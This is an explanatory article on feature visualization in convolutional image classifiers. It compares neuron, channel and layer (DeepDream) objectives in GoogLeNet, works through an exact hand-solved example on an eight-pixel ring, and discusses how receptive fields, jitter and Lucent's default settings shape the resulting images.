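# Neuron, Channel and Layer Objectives in Feature Visualization

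## What is maximized: neurons, channels and layers of a convolutional network

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks trained to recognise images. A researcher picks a part of the network and generates an image, usually starting from random noise, that makes this part respond as strongly as possible. If the image fills with fur, the part probably has something to do with fur. The method dates back to 2009, and researchers mostly apply it to convolutional networks, which process every region of an image with the same small set of operations.

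The part being maximized can be a single number inside the network, a grid of numbers, or a layer made up of hundreds of such grids. These tend to produce, respectively, one pattern, the same pattern repeated many times, or a mixture of many patterns. The pictures differ because of how a convolutional layer arranges its numbers.

### A convolutional layer

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small template of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. Among patches of equal overall strength, the result is largest for the patch that looks most like the template.

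GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, is a good example because much of the work on feature visualization uses it. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network for the 2014 ImageNet image recognition contest. It takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Each filter in its first layer covers 7 × 7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time (a "stride" of 2), so it is applied at 112 × 112 positions. At each position, the filter sums 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 products, using the same 147 weights every time ("shared weights"). The layer has 64 filters, so its output for one image is a block of 112 × 112 × 64 numbers.

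A convolutional layer outputs a block of numbers called the activation tensor. Two indices, x and y, give the position, and a third, z, gives the channel. Fixing z and letting x and y vary gives the feature map of one channel, a coarse map of where in the image the channel's filter found a match. Fixing all three gives a single number, the activation of one neuron. Most networks then apply the ReLU function, max(0, a), to each activation a, which replaces negative values with zero.

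Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a layer needs. *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that connecting every pixel of a one-megapixel grayscale image to every cell of an equally large output grid would take 10¹² weights. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters that maps a colour image to 64 channels needs 1,792 parameters, whatever the size of the image.

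Each later layer does the same thing to the activation tensor of the layer before it. A popular target for visualization is the GoogLeNet layer that Szegedy and colleagues list as inception (4a) and that visualization software calls mixed4a. For a full-size image, its activation tensor measures 14 × 14 × 512, which gives 512 channels of 196 neurons each, or 100,352 neurons in all. Each neuron depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* notes that a 3 × 3 layer at stride 1 widens the receptive field by only two pixels, and that larger strides speed up the growth. The window sizes and strides in the GoogLeNet paper imply that receptive fields in mixed4a are between 107 and 171 pixels wide, depending on the filter. The receptive fields of neighbouring neurons are offset by only 16 pixels, so they overlap almost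 completely.

### What happens when the image shifts

Suppose a dog's ear moves ten pixels to the right. A convolution at stride 1 gives the same responses as before, ten pixels further to the right. This property is translation equivariance, and it follows from weight sharing in one line. The output at position p is the bias plus the sum, over offsets a, of K[a] · X[p + a], where K is the filter and X the image. Shift the image by v, and the sum at p becomes that of K[a] · X[p − v + a], which is exactly what the layer used to output at p − v. The step works because K does not depend on p. (Invariance is a different property: there the output stays the same wherever the ear goes.)

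In real networks the property holds only roughly, mainly because of strides. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with max-pooling, which shrinks a grid by keeping the largest number in each window. Keeping the larger number of each pair in the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the signal is first shifted by one step, wrapping around at the end, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. Strided convolutions have the same problem. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) shows that a convolution with stride s is equivariant only under shifts by multiples of s.

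These restrictions grow with depth. Zhang measured this in a VGG network, another standard image classifier. Every layer before the first downsampling was perfectly equivariant. Equivariance then held only for shifts by multiples of a certain number of pixels, and each downsampling doubled that number. GoogLeNet halves its grid four times before mixed4a, so exact equivariance can be expected there only for shifts by multiples of 16 pixels. According to *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), activation functions also disrupt equivariance for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. The image borders add further distortion, and most neurons in mixed4a have receptive fields that extend past the edge of the image.

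Even so, a channel that responds to fur in one corner of the image usually responds to fur in another, though not always.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

The literature uses terms like "neuron" and "unit" loosely. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) uses "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably. In the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, "unit" can refer to a neuron, a channel, an entire layer or an output class. The tutorial for Lucid, a widely used feature visualization library, opens with the comment "Visualizing a neuron is easy!" and a line of code that maximizes all of channel 476 in mixed4a, which has 196 neurons if the image is full size.

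Conflating neurons and channels is understandable because all the neurons in a channel share one filter. They are in a sense one detector applied at many positions, and someone who wants to know what the detector responds to may not care about the position. But position matters a great deal when comparing objectives, so from here on "neuron" always means one entry of the activation tensor, at one channel and one position, and "channel" means all the neurons that share a filter.

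### Activation maximization

The basic procedure comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. Researchers at the time could inspect a network's first layer by displaying its weights as small images, but they had no equally direct way to look at later layers. One option was to search the dataset for the images that activate a neuron most. That leaves open how many images to keep, and what exactly they have in common. Erhan and colleagues dropped the restriction to existing images and posed an optimization problem instead:

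x* = argmax h(θ, x), over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the activation of the chosen neuron, θ is the network's weights and biases, and ρ fixes the overall strength of the image. Without a limit like this, increasing the image's contrast could raise the activation of a first-layer neuron indefinitely.

They solved it by gradient ascent and named the technique activation maximization. Training a network means computing how the error changes with each weight and then adjusting the weights. Activation maximization uses the same machinery with the roles swapped: the weights stay frozen, and the computer works out how the activation changes with each pixel. It then moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation,

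xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂h/∂x,

where ε is the step size, and repeats. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the images in the dataset, and stopped when the activation no longer rose by much.

They trained deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders, two kinds of network that learn without labels, on 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 patches of natural images. These networks were small by later standards and were not convolutional. For a given neuron, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern. This surprised them because the function being maximized is not guaranteed to have a single peak. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and found that it mostly activated the neuron it came from and not the others. With 20 × 20 patches, the runs no longer converged to a single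 pattern.

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) left convolutional networks to future work. The layers it studied had no spatial positions and each hidden unit was a single number, so there was no need to choose between a neuron and a channel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes how the technique was next used on a deep autoencoder, and then applies it to convolutional classifiers. In a convolutional network, the objective also has to specify how to treat the spatial positions x and y.

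### The three objectives

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the options in a compact notation that has become standard. In this notation, layerₙ is the activation tensor of layer n, a colon means "all values of this index", and sums are implicit. The last column of the table gives the number of neurons involved for mixed4a and a full-size image.

| Objective | Shorthand | Quantity to maximize | Neurons in mixed4a |
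|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layerₙ[x, y, z] | one activation | 1 |
| Channel | layerₙ[:, :, z] | sum of one channel's activations over all x and y | 196 |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layerₙ[:, :, :]² | sum of the squares of all activations over x, y and z | 100,352 |

Some software uses a mean where the table has a sum. For example, *Native Objectives*, a page in the documentation of the Lucent library, defines the channel objective as a mean over the H × W positions of the feature map. For an image of fixed size, the mean and the sum differ only by a constant factor, so the same image maximizes both. The square in the table's third row, however, can change which image is best. In layers that have negative activations, it makes a strongly negative activation count as much as a strongly positive one. DeepDream, the 2015 Google project that made such images famous, used this objective.

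Software often maximizes the activations before the ReLU. After the ReLU, a neuron with a negative input has zero activation and zero gradient, so gradient ascent that starts there makes no progress. Erhan and colleagues also maximized the total input to a unit, before its nonlinearity.

Most published images come from the second row. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of the pictures in their article, and *Learned Features* explains that a network can have millions of neurons, too many to look at one by one. Covering mixed4a takes 512 pictures with the channel objective and 100,352 with the neuron objective.

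### Why plain ascent produces noise

Running the 2009 update rule on a modern classifier without further precautions produces a disappointing picture. Nguyen and colleagues show one for the output "bell pepper" that looks like coloured static to a person, although the network confidently classifies it as a bell pepper.

Part of the explanation is that gradient ascent can change each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image separately, and hardly any of the possible combinations look like a photograph. Training constrained the network's behaviour only on photographs, so many other images drive an activation up for no reason a human would recognise. Olah and colleagues connect these images to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier misclassify them.

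That explains the strange images but not why the strangeness is so fine-grained, for which Olah and colleagues point to strides and pooling, though they say they do not fully understand the effect. GoogLeNet's downsampling steps use pooling windows three entries wide that move two entries at a time, so along each axis every second entry falls into two windows and the rest into only one. When the computer traces the gradient back towards the pixels, the entries in two windows can collect contributions from both, which creates a checkerboard in the gradient. Each further strided step adds another checkerboard, and gradient ascent carries them all into the image.

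The noise can appear even when the optimization succeeds. In the Lucid tutorial, channel 476 of mixed4a reaches a value of about 2,420 after 512 steps when nothing restrains the image. If the program shifts the image randomly by up to two pixels at each step, the value is 1,853, and with a heavy set of shifts, scalings and rotations it is 1,196. These are single runs, and the heavy set also pads the image, which changes the area being averaged. Still, the ordering is what one would expect if the noisy image meets the objective better. Removing the noise therefore requires changing the objective, or at least how the program optimizes the image.

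### The 2017 recipe

Olah and colleagues do both. The first part of their method is transformation robustness. Before each step, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a random factor (0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05), rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away. The image must therefore score well after small random changes, which a dog's snout easily does but static that depends on the exact alignment of pixels and strides does not.

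The second ingredient is to adjust the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier coefficients) instead of its pixels, with the frequencies scaled so that all carry equal energy. In natural images the broad, slow waves carry most of the energy, so after this scaling broad shapes form quickly and fine grain forms slowly. The program treats colour similarly, using correlations between red, green and blue that Olah and colleagues measured in the training set. These changes alter the path of steepest ascent but not the set of possible images or their scores. Olah and colleagues could not tell for sure whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

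The optimization runs for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each variable.

This recipe is the same for a neuron, a channel and a layer. In Lucent, the objective, the description of the image, the optimizer and the transformations are separate arguments of one function, so a user can change the objective and leave the rest alone. The gradient of one activation differs greatly in size from that of a sum of 100,352 squares, but Adam divides out the overall scale, so a single learning rate can serve for all three objectives. If a neuron image and a channel image come from the same network with the same settings, the difference between them therefore comes from the objective, apart from variation due to the random start.

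Comparing objectives requires matching the other settings. A second Lucid notebook keeps the objective fixed, at channel 452 of the layer mixed4b, and changes only the restraints on the image to reproduce the contrast between noise and legible pictures. By default, Lucent rotates the image by up to 10 degrees and scales it by up to 10 percent, about twice as much as the 2017 article. The same shift can also affect objectives somewhat differently. The two random shifts can add up to 24 pixels, which is one and a half grid steps in mixed4a. This barely affects a channel objective, since the pattern slides from one neuron of the channel to the next. A single neuron has a fixed position, so the pattern has to activate it even when it lands off-centre.

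## The three objectives solved by hand for a small filter

For a deep network, a computer has to search for the best image for an objective, and the search may end before finding it. For a single small layer, however, the best image can be calculated exactly by hand.

The example image is one row of eight grey pixels. A value of 0 is mid-grey, positive values are lighter and negative values are darker. Pixel 8 is next to pixel 1, so the row forms a ring with no borders. The squares of the eight values must add up to 1, which is the limit Erhan and colleagues placed on an image's strength, with ρ = 1.

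The layer has one channel and no bias. Its filter is w = (−1, 2, −1), so the neuron at position p outputs

y[p] = −x[p−1] + 2x[p] − x[p+1].

This is a simple edge filter. The output is large where a pixel is lighter than both its neighbours, and zero where all three are the same. There are eight positions and therefore eight neurons.

### One neuron

The neuron at position p depends on only three pixels, so brightness elsewhere in the row doesn't increase its activation. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality determines how to divide the brightness among the three. If we multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the products, the total is at most the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of its sum of squares. The total reaches this maximum only if one list is a positive multiple of the other.

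Here the lists are the filter, with length √(1 + 4 + 1) = √6, and the image, with length 1. The activation is therefore at most √6 ≈ 2.45. Only one image reaches this maximum. It has a single copy of the filter, scaled to (−1, 2, −1)/√6, at the neuron's position and is mid-grey everywhere else.

The same argument works for any neuron in a first layer. Erhan and colleagues noted that the best pattern there is proportional to the filter. Lecture notes from Stanford (2011) give the formula for a small network trained on 10 × 10 patches of natural images, in which each pixel of the best pattern equals the corresponding weight divided by the norm of the weight vector. The resulting pictures of the network's 100 hidden units show edges at various positions and angles.

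The best patch depends on how the image is limited, though. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) works through a 3 × 3 colour filter and finds that the best patch is roughly the filter itself if the objective includes a penalty on the sum of squared pixel values. Without the penalty, the best patch has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 elsewhere, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1. For the edge filter that would be (0, 1, 0), which preserves the signs of the weights but not their sizes. In the textbook, pixels outside the receptive field also keep their starting values, whereas in the ring they must be mid-grey, because any other value would leave less brightness for the three useful pixels.

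### One channel before the ReLU

The channel objective adds up all eight outputs. Each pixel enters this sum three times, once with weight 2 and twice with weight −1, so its total contribution is zero. In general,

Σ y[p] = (sum of the weights) × (sum of the pixels),

and here the first factor is −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. The objective is zero for every possible image. Its gradient is zero too, so gradient ascent has nothing to climb, wherever it starts. The same is true of any linear filter whose weights add up to zero, whatever its size, as long as the image wraps around.

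If a filter's weights don't sum to zero, the channel objective depends only on the image's total brightness, so the best image is uniformly light or uniformly dark. A channel objective on a single linear layer therefore never produces a pattern.

Borders can produce what looks like a pattern but doesn't show what the filter detects. Suppose the row has two ends and the layer treats the missing neighbours as zeros, as many real layers do. Each end pixel then loses one of its two −1 contributions, and the sum over positions becomes x[1] + x[8]. The best image has two light pixels, one at each end, and scores √2.

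In deeper layers the choice between values before and after the ReLU is less stark, because the earlier layers already contain ReLUs.

### One channel after the ReLU

After the ReLU, positive and negative responses no longer cancel. The best image now alternates between +1/√8 and −1/√8 around the ring. The output is 4/√8 ≈ 1.41 at each light pixel and −1.41 at each dark pixel, which the ReLU sets to zero. The four light pixels give a total of 5.66.

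A single copy of the filter scores less than the alternating image, which is the best image for this objective. The copy's eight outputs are 6, −4, −4, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, each divided by √6, and the positive ones add up to 8/√6 ≈ 3.27. The order is reversed on the neuron objective, where the single copy is best and scores 2.45, while the alternating image scores only 1.41.

To prove that no image beats 5.66, start from the fact that the outputs add up to zero. The positive ones must then make up exactly half of the sum of absolute values:

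Σ max(0, y[p]) = ½ Σ |y[p]|.

Next, apply Cauchy–Schwarz to the list of absolute values and a list of eight ones:

Σ |y[p]| ≤ √8 · √(Σ y[p]²).

It remains to bound the sum of squares. Any row of eight pixels is a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cycles around the ring. The filter leaves the shape of each wave unchanged and multiplies its strength by a factor, the gain. For a wave with k cycles the gain is 2 − 2cos(2πk/8), which comes to 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 and 4. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of squares of a row equals the sum of squares of its wave strengths, suitably scaled. The filter can therefore increase an image's sum of squares by a factor of at most 4² = 16, and the image's own sum of squares is 1. Putting the three steps together,

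Σ max(0, y[p]) ≤ ½ · √8 · 4 ≈ 5.66.

The last step is an equality only if all of the image's strength is in the wave with four cycles, which is the alternating image. So only the alternating image and the same image shifted by one pixel reach the maximum.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves the general version for two-dimensional images with many channels. For one filter on a wrapped image, the gains are the magnitudes of the filter's Fourier transform. The paper computes the gains of an entire layer in two lines of code.

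### Why repetition pays

The alternating image has the larger sum because its brightness is spread out. Suppose n copies of a pattern share the budget equally and are too far apart to interact. Each copy is weaker by a factor of √n, and so is its response, but the n responses add up to √n times the response to a single full-strength copy. For a single neuron, the same division lowers the response by a factor of √n, because the neuron responds to only one of the copies.

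Two copies of the edge filter on opposite sides of the ring score 4.62, which is √2 times 3.27. Four separate copies would score 6.53, but they don't fit, because each is three pixels wide and the ring has only eight pixels. In the alternating image, neighbouring copies share their dark pixels, which makes each copy a poorer match for the filter. The three pixels around each light one are in the proportions −1 : 1 : −1, whereas the filter's weights are −1 : 2 : −1.

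Lucent's documentation predicts that the channel objective will repeat a feature and that the neuron objective will show it once. This holds on the ring, except that the repeated unit is not an exact copy of the neuron's best pattern. Reading the weights off the alternating image would give a middle weight that is wrong by half.

The repetition also appears step by step if we start from the single copy and repeatedly replace the image with the gradient of the channel objective, rescaled to strength 1. This is gradient ascent with very large steps. After one step, there is a new light pixel two places away on each side of the original, and the score is 5.12. After the second step, the image alternates all the way round and the score is 5.66.

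Other starting points can lead to worse results, such as the image (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, 2, −2)/√20, which has three light pixels at uneven distances. The channel has positive outputs only at those three pixels, and they add up to 4.47. Any small change to the image lowers the score, so even with eight pixels and one filter, gradient ascent can get stuck at a repeated pattern that is not the best one.

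### The sum of squares

The layer has only one channel, so the proof above also gives the maximum of the layer objective. The alternating image again reaches it, with a score of 16. Half of that score comes from the four outputs of −1.41. The single copy scores (36 + 16 + 16 + 1 + 1)/6 ≈ 11.67.

The alternating image maximizes the layer objective as well as the channel objective, but here the reason is that it is the wave with the largest gain. Repeating a pattern does not in itself increase the layer objective. If n well-separated copies share the budget, each response shrinks by a factor of √n and its square by a factor of n, so the sum of the squares is unchanged.

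### A second channel

We now add a second channel to the layer, with the filter 1.5 · (1, 2, 1) = (1.5, 3, 1.5). This filter responds most strongly to uniform brightness, with a gain of 6 for a flat image and 0 for the alternating one. This is the reverse of the edge filter, which responds most strongly to the alternating image.

A flat image, with every pixel at 1/√8, produces 6/√8 ≈ 2.12 at each of the eight positions of the new channel, and the squares of these outputs add up to 36. The edge channel outputs zero everywhere on a flat image, so it adds nothing. For waves with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cycles, the two channels' squared gains add up to 36, 26.57, 13, 12.43 and 16. The flat image is the wave with 0 cycles, which has the largest total, so by Parseval's theorem it is optimal.

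The table shows how the three images score on each objective. The neuron objective uses the edge channel's neuron at a light pixel or, in the image with a single copy, at the middle of that copy.

| Image | Edge neuron | Edge channel, before ReLU | Edge channel, after ReLU | Sum of squares, edge channel only | Sum of squares, both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single copy of the edge filter | 2.45 | 0 | 3.27 | 11.67 | 13.92 |
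| Alternating | 1.41 | 0 | 5.66 | 16 | 16 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

The DeepDream objective includes all the units of a layer, and Nguyen and colleagues describe DeepDream images as the product of activating them all at once. The best image doesn't necessarily activate every unit, though. In the flat image, eight of the sixteen neurons have an activation of exactly zero. The sum of squares doesn't require every channel to take part, and it is largest when the whole budget goes into whatever the layer amplifies most.

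The factor of 1.5 decided the outcome. With the filter (1, 2, 1), the flat and alternating images would tie at 16, as would any blend of the two within the budget, such as ½, 0, ½, 0, … With a factor below 1, the alternating image would score higher, and the second channel would be the one contributing nothing.

The scale of a channel can be arbitrary. If we multiply a filter and its bias by 1.5, then divide the next layer's weights on that channel by 1.5, the network's final output stays the same for every image, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But the layer objective changes, and the image that maximizes it may change too. So a channel that dominates a norm doesn't necessarily have much effect on the network's output.

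An experiment by Sedghi and colleagues supports this. They trained a 32-layer image classifier whose convolutional layers had largest gains between 2.5 and 2.8. When they clipped these gains to at most 0.5 every 100 training steps, the test error fell from 6.2 to 5.3 percent. The network could therefore classify well without strong amplification in these layers, although its normalization layers could rescale the signal afterwards.

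The maximum in the ring is a pure pattern, except in a tie, so it also doesn't match actual DeepDream pictures, which mix many patterns. Explaining the mixtures requires looking at how the ascent proceeds from its starting image.

### What a deep network adds

Unlike the ring, most real images have borders. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the Fourier argument is not exact when a layer pads with zeros. Sedghi and colleagues treat the wrapped version as an approximation to the padded one. The approximation is good for the edge filter. With zeros beyond the two ends, the largest gain is 3.88 instead of 4, and the maximum sum of squares is 15.05 instead of 16. The best image still alternates, but it fades towards the ends.

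Depth alone does not change much either, because stacking linear convolutions gives another linear convolution with a wider filter. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) proves that for any stack of such layers at stride 1, with wrapped images, some single wave always has the largest gain of any input direction. This remains true with normalization layers and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With a strided layer, the largest gain can require a combination of several waves that become indistinguishable on the coarser grid. However many linear layers there are, the image with the largest sum of squares is still either flat or some arrangement of stripes.

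An optimised image can show recognisable objects only if the network has nonlinear functions between its layers. With ReLUs there, the gain depends on the image, since changing the pixels can switch neurons in later layers on or off. No fixed list of gains therefore determines the best image. The neuron objective also becomes harder to maximise, because it has one peak for a first-layer neuron but may have many for a deeper one.

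Tsuzuku and Sato warn that the linear approximation may be poor for deep nonlinear networks, but their experiments suggest that it still partly holds. Adding a single wave pattern to ordinary images changed various classifiers' predictions for around 40 percent of inputs when no pixel value changed by more than 10 out of 255, and for around 70 percent when the limit was 20. It seems plausible that the fine patterns in unrestrained feature visualizations come partly from the same sensitivity, though *Feature Visualization* attributes them more to strides and pooling.

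The example also leaves out the restraints that make published images legible. One such restraint shifts the image at random before each step, by one pixel to the left, one to the right or not at all, with equal probability. On a ring this doesn't change the channel objective. For the single neuron, the effective filter becomes the average of three shifted copies, (−1, 1, 0, 1, −1)/3, and the best image becomes (−½, ½, 0, ½, −½). The centre pixel is now grey instead of light, with a light pixel on either side. The average activation is 0.67, while the original image, with its single copy of the filter, would now average −0.27. A one-pixel shift is large for a filter three pixels wide, and the shifts used on GoogLeNet are much smaller relative to the receptive fields in its middle layers. Still, the picture of a neuron depends partly on the restraints.

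## One neuron at one position

On the ring of eight pixels, the limit on total brightness kept every pixel except the neuron's three mid-grey. The 2017 recipe has no such limit, so the neuron determines only part of its picture, and the starting noise and the program's settings determine the rest.

### Where the gradient is zero

If no chain of filters connects a pixel to the neuron, the derivative of the activation with respect to that pixel is exactly zero, so plain gradient ascent on pixels never changes it from its starting value. For a neuron near the middle of mixed4a and a 224-pixel image, this applies to between 42 and 77 percent of the pixels, depending on the width of the receptive field.

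Inside the receptive field, the gradient is usually strongest near the centre. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A pixel affects a neuron through every path of filter positions that links the two, and a central pixel has many more paths than one at the edge.

If a stack of layers processes a row of pixels with filters three pixels wide and all weights equal to 1, the gradient of a first-layer neuron over its receptive field is 1, 1, 1. For a second-layer neuron it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and for a third-layer neuron it is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions, the gradient at each pixel is the product of the values for its row and column, so for a third-layer neuron it is 49 at the central pixel and 1 at each corner.

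The profile approaches a bell curve as layers are added. For n layers with filters k pixels wide, its standard deviation is √(n(k² − 1)/12), while the full receptive field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. Twenty layers of three-pixel filters have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation is only 3.65 pixels, so about 95 percent of the gradient falls within the central 15 pixels. Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Its width grows with √n and that of the full field with n, so it takes up a shrinking share of the full field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) instead uses the term for the whole area that can influence a neuron, which is the receptive field as defined here.

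Real filters have unequal and often negative weights. If the weights are random with mean zero, the bell curve describes the variance of the gradient, not the gradient. In simulated networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective width grew as n to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. They also trained a network to label street scenes. Neurons in its top convolutional layer had receptive fields 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was only about 100 pixels across before training. After training it was almost 150 pixels across, about 7 percent of the full field's area.

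These are averages, and a particular neuron can be most sensitive elsewhere. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level* (Fu, 2023) ran gradient ascent on single neurons of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Optimizing for one neuron in the second layer produced a bright, ball-shaped object to the left of the centre of its receptive field.

How strongly the finished image fades towards the edge also depends on the optimizer. Under plain ascent, a pixel with a seventh of the gradient changes at a seventh of the speed. Adam sets a separate step size for each pixel, so a faint but steady gradient can move a pixel about as fast as a strong one. Fu compared optimizers, found that Adam's images were noisy and emphasized unimportant parts of the picture, and then went back to plain ascent. The 2017 recipe also uses Adam, but it optimizes waves instead of pixels, so the effect differs.

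### One pattern with its context

Even inside the receptive field, a second copy of the pattern 16 pixels to the right would be in the correct place for the channel's next neuron, but not for this one. The filters in each layer have different weights at different offsets, so the neuron's activation depends on how the parts are arranged, for example on an eye being above a snout rather than beside it. The ascent therefore tends to produce one arrangement in one place. Any surroundings that also raise the activation appear in the picture too.

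The "one pattern" a neuron produces can be a texture rather than a single object. According to *Feature Visualization*, channel 143 of mixed4a responds mostly to the texture of fur. Optimizing for one neuron in that channel would presumably produce a patch of fur about the size of the neuron's effective receptive field, with the texture repeating many times inside it.

Fu considers this confinement an advantage. A channel image amplifies the same feature at every position, and few photographs contain one feature everywhere. Fu thinks this is why DeepDream remained an artistic tool and why a scientific version should target single neurons. The argument is partly convincing, because a neuron image is at least the right size to compare with a patch of a photograph, but this doesn't make it more reliable in other respects.

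The starting image can affect the pattern as well as the background. Fu ran the ascent twice for each neuron, once from a blank image and once from the patch that activated the neuron most among 50,000 ImageNet images, and subtracted the patch from the second result. In the first layer the two results were identical, because the gradient there is the filter itself for any image. By the fourth layer they did not resemble each other.

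### What fills the rest of the canvas

If the program adjusts pixels directly, everything outside the receptive field keeps its starting noise. Lucent starts with very weak noise by default (a standard deviation of 0.01), so this area should look close to flat grey.

By default, however, Lucent adjusts waves, as the 2017 recipe does, and each wave extends across the whole canvas. A change can stay within a patch in the middle only if the waves cancel exactly everywhere else. They would if they all had the same scale, but the recipe makes broad waves move faster than fine ones. As a result, a plain gradient step changes the pixels by a blurred version of the original gradient. The blur spreads colour past the edge of the receptive field, and nothing removes it afterwards because the objective doesn't depend on those pixels. Soft shapes around the pattern in a neuron image can therefore come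 from the parameterization alone.

Random transformations also blur the boundary. When the program shifts the image before a step, the neuron's receptive field covers a different part of it, so the gradient reaches pixels it would otherwise miss. By default, Lucent applies two such shifts, known as jitter, of up to 8 and 4 pixels, which together can extend the affected region by 12 pixels on each side. The larger shifts of the 2017 recipe can extend it by 24. Over many steps, the widest receptive fields in mixed4a would then reach 219 of the canvas's 224 columns, though they would rarely reach the outermost of these.

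A different random start also changes the layout. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a sequel to *Feature Visualization*, notes that landmarks such as eyes appear in different places in different runs of the same objective. For a neuron, the pattern must stay near one position, but its parts and surroundings can still vary. If a detail outside the centre appears in only one of several runs, it is probably not needed to activate the neuron.

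### The default position

The neuron objective requires values for x and y. By default, Lucent uses the centre of the feature map. A map with an odd number of rows and columns has one central neuron. If the numbers are even, four neurons surround the centre, and Lucent uses the one at the bottom right. In the 14 × 14 map of mixed4a, this is the neuron in the eighth row and eighth column. If the grid of neurons were centred exactly on the image, this neuron would be 8 pixels below and 8 pixels to the right of the middle, so a slightly off-centre pattern is normal.

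A central neuron is a good default because the canvas has to contain the neuron's whole receptive field, or part of the pattern will be missing. In mixed4a, at most 16 of a channel's 196 neurons have receptive fields that fit inside a 224-pixel image for the widest filters, and at most 64 for the narrowest. All of these neurons are near the middle.

Rotation and scaling also move a pattern least when it is at the centre of the image. Rotating the image by 5 degrees about its centre leaves a central pattern in place but shifts a pattern 80 pixels from the centre by about 7 pixels. Lucent's maximum rotation of 10 degrees shifts it by 14 pixels, almost the distance between two neighbouring neurons in mixed4a. The same settings would therefore shift the pattern for a neuron far from the centre more than the pattern for a central one, and this alone might make their pictures look different.

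### Jitter and the fixed neuron

Write y[p] for the activation at position p of a channel, and suppose that jitter shifts the image by v grid steps with probability P(v). By equivariance, the neuron at p then outputs y[p − v], so the average objective is

Σ P(v) · y[p − v],

summed over all shifts v. A neuron objective with jitter is thus roughly a channel objective restricted to a small window, in which the likelier shifts count for more.

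The size of the window depends on the layer. In mixed4a, Lucent's maximum shift of 12 pixels is less than one grid step, so the pattern only has to work when it is slightly off-centre. In the first layer of GoogLeNet, where neighbouring neurons are two pixels apart, the same shift spans six steps in each direction, and the window contains 13 × 13 = 169 neurons. If the activation is measured after the ReLU, this could favour a small patch of repeated edges over a single edge. If it is measured before the ReLU, the optimum is an average of shifted filters, as on the ring, and most of the filter's structure can cancel out. Jitter that suits a middle layer may therefore be far too strong for an early one.

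Shifting the image changes a channel sum much less. If the image moves by one grid step in mixed4a, 182 of the 196 activations reappear one place further along, apart from disturbances near the borders, and only one row or column of 14 has new content. Smaller shifts can change the sum a little because of the strides. Global average pooling computes this sum up to a constant factor, and *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that it makes VGG-based classifiers far less sensitive to shifts. A weak periodic sensitivity remains, which the paper traces to the pooling layers further down.

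Jitter and similar image transformations are still standard. *SALVE* (2025), a study of features in image classifiers, pads, jitters, scales, rotates and crops the image at each step, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses Lucent's default transformations. A user who switches from a channel objective to a neuron objective without adjusting these settings also changes the effect the transformations have.

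### Would any other position do?

In a perfectly equivariant network, the best images for two neurons in the same channel would show the same picture at different positions. This can hold even in a network with strides, because neighbouring neurons in mixed4a are 16 pixels apart and equivariance can be exact for shifts of that size. Strides can disrupt equivariance for shifts between multiples of 16 pixels, which jitter constantly produces.

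Borders are a bigger problem, because most convolutional layers pad their input with zeros. Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has all weights equal to 1 and the image has the value 1 everywhere. The output is 9 in the interior, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners. A uniform image therefore produces an output with lower values around the border, and each further 3 × 3 layer can spread this effect one position inwards.

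Even a shallow network shows the effect. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) took a classifier with two convolutional layers and global average pooling, and shifted 100 small test images by one pixel in each of eight directions. The predicted class stayed the same in 85 percent of cases. The paper attributes the failures to padding and stride, but both layers had stride 1, which leaves the borders as the explanation, including the strip of zeros that each shift added to the image.

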